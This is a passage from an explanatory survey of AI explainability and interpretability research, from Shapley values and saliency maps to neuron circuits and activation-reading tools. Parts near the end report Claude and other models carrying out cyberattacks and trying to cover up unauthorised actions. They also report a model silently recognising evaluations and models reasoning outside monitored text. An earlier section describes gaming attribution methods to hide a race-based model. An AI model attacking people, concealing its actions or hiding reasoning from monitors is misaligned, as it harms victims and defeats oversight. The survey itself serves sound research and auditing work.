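$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12(1-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-0.5) = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{postcode}} = \tfrac12(0.5-0.5) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.$$

Both pairs add up to 0.5, and both are correct. The conditional values measure how much learning an input changes what we expect the model to output. The postcode gets credit because it reveals the income. The interventional values measure how much the output changes if we set an input and leave the others alone. The postcode gets no credit because the model doesn't use it.

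### The dispute over Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, which are hard to compute. To simplify the calculation, they allowed users to assume that the inputs are independent, which produces the interventional version. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that the interventional version is the right quantity and that others should stop trying to "improve" it. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional averages for risk management, because the interventional version runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur.

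To give the postcode a value of zero in the lender's model, the interventional calculation has to run the model on an applicant with a postcode of 1 and an income of 0, and no such person exists. Suppose a second lender's model uses only the postcode. The two models make the same decision about every real applicant, and in both, the conditional values are 0.25 for postcode and 0.25 for income. The interventional values differ between the models, but only because the models give different outputs for applicants who don't exist.

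A dishonest lender could exploit this. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) describes work by Slack and colleagues (2020), who took models that relied solely on a sensitive input such as race and changed their behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The Shapley values then gave race no credit, although race still determined the output for every realistic case. Taufiq and colleagues propose setting inputs as the interventional version does but averaging only over realistic combinations, which protects against the trick. However, when two inputs always agree, only the matching combinations are realistic, so the shares return to 0.25 each and no longer show which input the model uses.

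### Finding the smallest change that alters the output

A refused applicant may care less about how much each input contributed to the decision than about what would have led to an approval. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which state what change to the input would have changed the output. They intended these explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them or get a different result next time.

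Finding a counterfactual is a search. Starting from the applicant's data $x$, the computer looks for nearby data $x'$ that produce the desired output $y'$, for example by minimising

$$\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $d$ measures how far the data have moved and $\lambda$ sets how closely the output must match.

Suppose a lender's score is income minus twice the debt, in thousands of pounds, and it approves anyone who scores at least 20. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 10 and is refused. The applicant would have been approved with an income of 40, or with a debt of 5. If the distance $d$ weights income and debt equally, the search returns the change in debt, since 5 is less than 10. If $d$ gives debt three times the weight of income, the search returns the change in income, since 10 is less than 15. Both explanations are true, and the choice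 of $d$ determines which one the applicant is given.

Anyone who can run the model can easily verify a counterfactual by entering the changed data. But a counterfactual gives little information about the model's other behaviour, and the applicant may be unable to make the suggested change. An accurate counterfactual can also be useless as an explanation, because the smallest change to an image that alters the output may be too faint to see.

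### Saliency maps

Changing pixels one at a time is slow when a photograph has hundreds of thousands of them. Training already computes how the error changes with each parameter, and the same calculus gives the slope of the output $S$ with respect to each pixel:

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}.$$

Colouring the pixels by the size of these slopes produces a saliency map. The calculation requires access to the parameters, but nobody has to interpret them.

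A slope describes only the effect of very small changes. If the output equals the input up to 1 and then stays at 1, the slope at an input of 3 is zero, although lowering the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the slopes on the way from a baseline (often a black image) to the actual input, then multiplying by the distance between them. With a baseline of 0, the slope in this example is 1 for the first third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the input's score is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Other variants include SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of noisy copies of the input; GradCAM, which uses slopes at a late layer; and guided backpropagation, which discards negative slopes as it works back through the network.

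Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested these maps by replacing a network's parameters with random numbers. If a map looks the same afterwards, it cannot be explaining anything the network learned. They randomised Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs, in 17 stages from the output backwards and compared the maps at each stage. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation and a variant that combines it with GradCAM did not, however much of the network they randomised.

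With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages, even though the ranking of pixels from most negative to most positive lost its correlation with the original almost at once. The outline remained because the method multiplies slopes by the image itself. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training examples and did no better than chance on new images, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no model, produced very similar pictures.

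*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the test depends on the data. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed. The 2018 result therefore doesn't apply to every task, but it still shows that a convincing map of an ordinary photograph can depend very little on the network.

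Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier, found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a map that changes with the parameters depends on them somehow but can still highlight the wrong pixels.

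### When methods disagree

Analysts often run several of these methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against denial in another.

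Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One dataset contained seven facts and a risk score for each of 4,937 criminal defendants. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, LIME and SHAP agreed well when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001 with each other.

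Some of this disagreement is harmless. If a model multiplies an input by 3 and the applicant's value equals the average, the gradient is 3 and the Shapley value is 0. The gradient measures the effect of a small change in the input, and the Shapley value measures the input's contribution to the prediction's difference from the average prediction. The disagreement becomes a problem when people treat both as measures of the same thing, importance.

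Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 or 25 researchers and engineers (the paper gives both figures) and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Participants chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements in which it appeared.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposed making agreement part of training, so that a developer can choose how much a model's explanations differ. This reduces conflicts between explanations by changing the model, but two methods can still agree on a wrong answer. The paper takes no position on whether such explanations make models transparent and treats them as signals to use alongside other checks.

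### What an attribution cannot establish

A positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the input would raise the output, and a zero does not guarantee that the input makes no difference, although people commonly read them that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved both points in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) for methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus its average. It is linear if, when a model just adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit for its own effect.

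Suppose a credit model uses only income, an applicant scores 0.6 and the average score is 0.5. Completeness requires income to get an attribution of +0.1, the difference between the two scores. But the score could be rising or falling at this applicant's income, and the attribution would be the same as long as the applicant's score stayed at 0.6 and the average at 0.5.

The theorem generalises this. A user looks at an attribution and decides whether the model has some property near the applicant, such as a rising score. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the property in models that have it, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out in models that lack it, both for the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

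$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin toss already achieves with 0.5 for each. The proof assumes that the comparison data include cases outside the neighbourhood in question and that the model could be any of a rich class of functions, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size meet. Someone who knows more about the particular model could do better.

They therefore also tested real networks, ten for each of eight standard datasets. The task was to tell from the attributions whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method beat guessing by much on images.

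Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of patients' survival. The criteria may well have had no effect, but the values alone could not show this.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete when inputs are strongly correlated and several models fit the data equally well. A computer has checked the proof. A complete ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. In the example of the two lenders, a faithful ranking puts income first for one lender's model and postcode first for the other's. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, because they fit the data equally well. A ranking can meet both requirements only by leaving the two inputs unordered, which makes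 it incomplete.

### Whether explanations help people judge a model

In an early experiment on such explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, and no husky, stood in snow. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, first without LIME's explanations and then with them. The number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

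The explanations seem to have helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without them. The fault was also easy to recognise once highlighted, and the experiment could not show whether the students would have kept trusting a good model.

In another experiment, with a more demanding measure of success, they asked people recruited online, who had no expertise in machine learning, to choose between the newsgroup classifier and a version without many of its misleading words. The original did better on held-out messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but worse on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Most people who saw the explanations chose the version that did better on the websites. In a further experiment, similar recruits made the original classifier considerably more accurate on the websites by deleting words that looked irrelevant, in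 three rounds that took about 11 minutes in all.

An explanation can also raise confidence in a wrong answer. Inception's top label for a picture of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar", and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that this kind of explanation "enhances trust" even when the label is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. They did not test this claim, and knowing that an error is reasonable does not help someone who needs the right label.

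Krishna and colleagues summarise less encouraging work. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists did not understand such tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people could become worse at noticing and correcting a model's mistakes when the model was supposedly easy to interpret. The second finding concerns models with visible workings rather than explanations computed afterwards, but it is still a reason not to measure success by how well people feel they understand. The wolf and newsgroup experiments went well because the faults were visible as snow or stray words. To interpret a Shapley value, people also need to know which question it was computed to answer.

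### Questions these methods can answer

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) concluded that the conditional and interventional versions of these explanations both "introduce serious issues". Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including both creators of SHAP, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that each version works when it fits the question.

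To study a model's own behaviour, researchers trained one on loans from the lending site LendingClub. For each applicant, they set up to ten of the highest-ranked inputs to their average values and ran the model again. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. To study the world behind the data, they used data on the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because it spread credit across genes that vary together instead of favouring the few that a particular model used.

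The conditional version can also reveal proxies. For a model that predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, it assigned credit to body-mass index, which was not an input. An inspector who suspects that a lender's decisions track postcode would want the value of 0.25, while an applicant who wonders whether moving would help needs the value of 0.

The reply is persuasive for questions this specific, but it requires the user to say what is being compared, whether other inputs stay fixed or vary with the one in question, and whether the model behaves sensibly on any unrealistic inputs the calculation needs. Bilodeau and colleagues add that all the methods they tested recover the effect of an input if the model is linear, and that gradients are reliable for small enough changes.

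For other questions, they recommend testing the exact change of interest by running the model many times. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether ten pixels of a watermark affect an X-ray classifier. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change to those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the same guarantee is infeasible for a whole X-ray.

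## Explanations from inside the network

Anyone who holds a network's parameters can change its internal numbers as well as its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability uses this access to explain what a network does in terms of its internal parts and their interactions. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations and look for a part that is active whenever something recognisable is present. This shows only a correlation, so they test their hypothesis about what the part does by switching the part off, turning it up or giving it the value it had on a different input, and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

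Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, applied this procedure to an oddity in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models. The model correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions they assembled. When they added a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance. They could not tell from the score alone whether the right answer was missing inside the model or present but unused.

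Anthropic's researchers traced the errors to attention, the step in which a model processing one token draws information from earlier ones. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature for refusal, and together they reduced the attention that went to the correct answer. If this caused the errors, turning down the refusal feature should restore the correct answers. Doing so raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the refusal feature is part of the cause, but turning it down might also help in some other way, and the model still got about nine questions wrong. Anthropic asked readers to treat the work like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

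### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons seem to have no single label, even though they are the obvious parts of a network to label. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example is a neuron in the early image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, January 2026) called polysemanticity widespread in language models.

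The usual explanation is superposition. On this account, a network with more features to store than neurons gives each feature a pattern across several neurons and lets the patterns overlap. Two numbers can hold three features this way if the features have directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

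The network stores the features that are present by adding their directions, which gives a pair of numbers $h$. It reads feature $i$ back by computing $\max(0,\; d_i \cdot h)$, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the three readings are 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two are present, their readings are both ½. If all three are present, the directions cancel out and every reading is 0. The scheme therefore works only for features that rarely occur together. The individual numbers in $h$ are also hard to label, because the first is 1 for the first feature and −½ for either of the others.

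*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes that a network with more features than neurons must have some neurons that correspond to more than one feature. But a neuron could respond to both cats and cars even in a network with more neurons than features, perhaps because a cat's face and the front of a car share a shape.

### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition scrambles the neurons, researchers have to unscramble them before they can label anything. For several years their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. In a simple version,

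$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where $x$ is the list of activations, $f$ is the longer list, $\hat{x}$ is the attempt to rebuild $x$ from it, and the remaining letters are parameters that training sets. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |f_j|.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each entry of $f$ by looking at the texts on which it is largest, and test the label by changing the entry. When Anthropic increased the activation of features related to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in all its answers.

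In *Methodological disaster zone*, his annotated lyrics for a comic song about the field, Potts (2026) explains why such demonstrations are inconclusive. The autoencoder always loses some information because the penalty stops it from copying the activations exactly. A higher penalty makes the features look cleaner but the reconstruction less trustworthy. Researchers can measure the effect of this loss by running the original network on the rebuilt activations, but in practice, he writes, they give such measures less weight than how interpretable the features look.

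Potts estimates that the computing for GemmaScope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders, cost between $210,000 and $350,000. He also helped create AxBench, a benchmark on which sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines at steering a model's behaviour. A later paper argued in response that sparse autoencoders can do better than those baselines.

### Attribution graphs

Labeling a feature doesn't explain how the model reached a particular answer. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers in its Transformer Circuits Thread on tracing the computation behind a single response. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram in which each node is a feature active on the prompt and each arrow shows how much one feature raised or lowered another, or the output. The finding that a model uses "Texas" as an intermediate step between "Dallas" and "Austin" came from such a graph.

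To make the arrows computable, researchers replace groups of neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce what the neurons compute rather than their activations. They also fix some other steps, such as the model's attention patterns, at their values for this prompt. Contributions then add up, so researchers can trace them back from the output. They discard the small ones, group related features and test the remaining diagram by changing features in the original model. Error nodes, which nobody can label, hold whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce.

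*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks including simple addition. It reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried. The team chose those prompts, so the figure doesn't show how often the method would work on the answers users ask about.

### Circuits made of neurons

The autoencoder and the transcoder both approximate the model, and researchers adopted them because they thought neurons were unusable. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, unfinished sentences such as "The athlete that the managers", after which "like" is correct and "likes" is not. Then they looked for the smallest set of neurons, or circuit, that makes the model prefer the right verb.

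To test a circuit, they set everything outside it to average values. If $m$ is the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that every part has its average value. If the whole model scores 5, the circuit alone 4.8 and nothing 1, faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also did the reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest. If the circuit was complete, the preference should disappear.

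About 200 neurons came close to a perfect result on both tests. Earlier work had found neurons much worse than autoencoder features, partly because it measured the neurons after the model had mixed their activations together. Measuring before that step made circuits about 100 times smaller. A better formula for ranking the neurons closed the remaining gap.

This kind of faithfulness is narrower than matching what the system computed, because it shows only that a circuit can produce the behaviour. A description of what the circuit's neurons do could still be wrong. But Arora and colleagues also found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and changing them changed which capital the model named.

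### Whether neurons can be labelled

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong diagnosis. He now rejects evidence he helped find in 2019, when he and Chris Olah traced a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network stored the car there for later layers to recover. He reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he also thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain.

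If networks mix unrelated things in one neuron because they have too few neurons, small networks should do so more than large ones. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and did not find this. Small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, and larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were easy to interpret in a version with the same size and training data and a better architecture. This is strong evidence that design faults caused much of the mixing in one image classifier, although it depends on his judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret.

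For language models, he relies on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He argues that many jobs that look unrelated grew out of one another. During training, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron for the Titanic seemed to fire on unrelated text until he noticed that the next word was often "boat".

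Someone who counts "iy" and "do it yourself" as separate jobs will get a lower figure from the same activations. Cammarata acknowledges this and adds that the figure also depends on how many weak activations are included. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises against relying too heavily on the figure.

He contrasts the 90% with a 2023 project he started at OpenAI, which found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure (5,203 of roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a much older model). The contrast is weak evidence of how much the science has improved, because the model, the unit studied and the test all changed. The OpenAI project scored how well a written explanation predicted a neuron's activations, which is a harder test to pass than whether a unit has one main function.

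*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* paraphrases three critics' reactions reported by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford said the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings, and objected that the essay gives outsiders an unrealistic view of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata acknowledged that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

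Cammarata's figure of 90% and Hilton's figure of 0.01% can both be right. A good label for a neuron may still fail on unfamiliar text, and even labels that predict every neuron's activity may not explain a whole answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written under Anthropic's Fellows Program, supported part of Cammarata's case a month later. Researchers had given up on neurons because a single neuron fires on unrelated inputs, a model may represent the same concept differently in different layers, and facts seem to involve many neurons. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the author of the fourth Gospel, and it adds "John" to the output in both cases.

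In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The 1% figure depends on the tool used to read concepts from a neuron's output, since concepts the tool misses are not counted. The existing automatic description of the "John" neuron covers only what activates it and does not mention John. A neuron can therefore need separate labels for what activates it and what it does.

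Superposition may also exist outside the neurons. In a language model, each neuron adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in that total but not in the neurons, because the total needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, researchers could label most neurons and still have trouble following a signal from one neuron to the next.

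### Whether a label predicts new behaviour

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons could be used to predict what makes them fire. AI agents ran experiments on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and wrote a description of each one. Given only the description, another model could distinguish passages that make the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. AI-written text based on the descriptions also made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

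In a more demanding test, they switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put in activations that a model had guessed token by token from the description. The guesses undid 73% of the reversible damage where the neuron fires strongly. Descriptions work less well for weak firings, and Tigges and colleagues say some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

The 95% result is less impressive than the other two because a description such as "mentions of Colorado" easily separates passages about Colorado from random text. Testing whether the description has the right scope would require passages about Utah, or about ski resorts elsewhere. Writing new text that excites a neuron is better evidence, because summarising passages already seen could not produce that result.

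testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that everything depends on which texts Goodfire used. People want explanations of neural networks largely because the networks do unexpected things in unfamiliar situations. The post therefore asks for tests on gibberish, on prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, and on invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. It also suggests asking whether an explanation predicts behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt. That is a fair minimum, since a neuron labelled "Colorado" that fires on a question about Colorado tells the reader nothing new.

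Some evidence from practical tasks meets this standard. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using the neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

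The neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models. In another test, Shone and Dunlap examined models from which developers had tried to remove hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone who could read only the models' answers might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

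### Whether the labels explain a whole answer

A complete set of labels can still leave an answer unexplained, as in the exclusive-or network that counts its inputs. Its output is the count minus twice the output of the neuron that detects when both inputs are on. If we subtract that neuron's output only once, both neurons keep their labels, but the network now computes "or", which gives 1 when either or both inputs are on. The labels are equally good in both networks, which differ in how they combine the neurons.

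Two neurons are easy to combine, but a language model uses many more, so it matters how many have to be considered. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer sends a token to a few of its many groups of neurons, or experts. On each token they kept the strongest activations in the chosen experts and set the weakest 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that setting 92.2% to zero meant keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons.

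They left untouched one additional expert, which runs on every token. When inneratom-ai counted it, the share of active neurons kept rose from about 8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share to 12% for the same 2.9% rise in loss. A small rise in average loss could also mean either slight harm to every token or serious harm to the few on which a difficult answer depends.

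inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9%. The models ranged from 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token still rose.

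| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These results show a limit on what labels can achieve, though they don't refute Cammarata's claim about labels, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, reading them at one per second would take more than three days for a single token, and an answer might have hundreds of tokens.

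The finding that 200 neurons control verb agreement is compatible with the counts in the table because it covers only part of a prediction. Arora and colleagues explained why a model prefers "like" to "likes", taking for granted everything that makes either verb a sensible continuation. The counts include everything that affects the prediction. An explanation from inside a network can therefore be short if someone specifies a contrast, such as why the model recommended refusing a loan instead of granting it, but is unlikely to be short if it has to account for every word of the recommendation.

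Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look selective partly because of how the models sort tokens. In two such models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the model sent to their expert. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Nobody has yet reported this check for the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

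### Whether a different circuit would explain it equally well

More than one explanation can pass all these tests, which researchers call the problem of identifiability. One example is the 85 rival parts that Méloux and colleagues found in a tiny exclusive-or network in 2025.

In a full-sized model, Arora and colleagues could explain the choice of verb about equally well with a circuit of neurons and with a circuit of autoencoder features. The two circuits might describe one process in different units, since a feature is a weighted mixture of neurons. But the size of the neuron circuit changed about 100-fold depending on where they measured the neurons, and it also changed with the formula they used to rank them. The size of such an explanation therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices.

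Potts points out that more than one set of features can give a sparse autoencoder zero reconstruction error at the same level of sparsity. The usual sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of the active features, so it is the same whether one feature with a value of 2 represents a concept or two features with values of 1 share it. Training again with different settings can produce different features, and the method does not show which ones the model uses.

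The penalty can even favour the wrong features. Suppose a network is given red and blue squares and circles, and stores colour and shape separately, as directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. An autoencoder with features for red, blue, square and circle rebuilds the activations for a red square perfectly with two features, each with a value of 1, for a total penalty of 2. An autoencoder with one feature for each combination also rebuilds them perfectly, but uses a single feature with a value of $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second set, although the network does not store "red square" as a unit. Only the first autoencoder has a feature for red that would also apply to a red triangle.

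Two explanations can fit every observed case and still predict different outputs for the next one. Researchers can sometimes decide between them by finding an input or an intervention for which the predictions differ, but they first have to think of the rival explanation. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that the difficulty is more basic, because the field has no clear account of what a circuit is or where one ends and another begins. The essay started as an attempt to explain how circuits compete during training, but CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that defining them was the real problem.

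A developer who only wants to stop a behaviour may be satisfied with any circuit that controls it. Someone who has to give the reason for a decision needs more, because two circuits with the same output can correspond to different reasons.

### Translating activations into words

Another group of methods translates the model's internal state into words instead of examining individual parts. The J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap used to read neurons' outputs, calculates slopes that show how small changes in a middle layer affect the model's final output. It averages these slopes over many positions in many texts to produce one fixed rule for turning the layer's activations into a list of words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, calculates the slopes for each group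 and gives little weight to the poor groups. It identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably.

A list of words leaves the reader to guess how they are related. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained models to write whole descriptions. Their method uses two copies of the model under study. The first copy, $V$, turns a list of activations $h$ into text. The second, $R$, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards both copies for reducing the gap between

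$$h \quad\text{and}\quad R(V(h)).$$

If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the text must have carried information about them. But the training doesn't directly reward text for being true or even readable. Suppose the activations show only that the user is a nurse, and the text is "a nurse in Leeds". The second copy can ignore "in Leeds" and rebuild the activations just as well, so the training doesn't penalize the invented detail. The two copies could also come to use a phrase as a code for something other than its ordinary meaning.

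Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways. They tested whether the descriptions revealed things that a reader could infer from the context, such as a user's gender or occupation, and found that the descriptions became more informative during training in all three Claude models they studied. They also compared individual descriptions with results from other interpretability methods and from varying the prompt. For example, if a description indicates that the model is treating a conversation as a test, a researcher can remove the signs of a test and see whether the behaviour changes.

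Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its auditors used the method and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. They supported these findings with independent methods. In a separate benchmark, AI agents had to find what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than those without, and could succeed even without the data that had caused the fault. These results are better evidence that the descriptions are informative than their fluency is, because the researchers knew the right answer in advance. They support using the descriptions to find leads, but each lead still needs to be checked separately.

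### What laboratories now use these tools for

Two of the leading interpretability teams no longer make a complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring whether its methods help (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. It had aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

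Lindsey describes two practical uses for the tools. One is investigating incidents after the fact. Claude and other models have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what was happening inside the model when it acted, or which part of the context led to its decision. The Anthropic team has put significant effort into these investigations.

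The other use is monitoring models while they run. Developers have mostly relied on reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Inspecting a model's activations could reveal what it doesn't write. Lindsey says this monitoring is increasingly urgent and that the team still has to improve, evaluate and deploy it.

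## What a system says about its own reasoning

Anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer, and it will reply in ordinary prose. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought.

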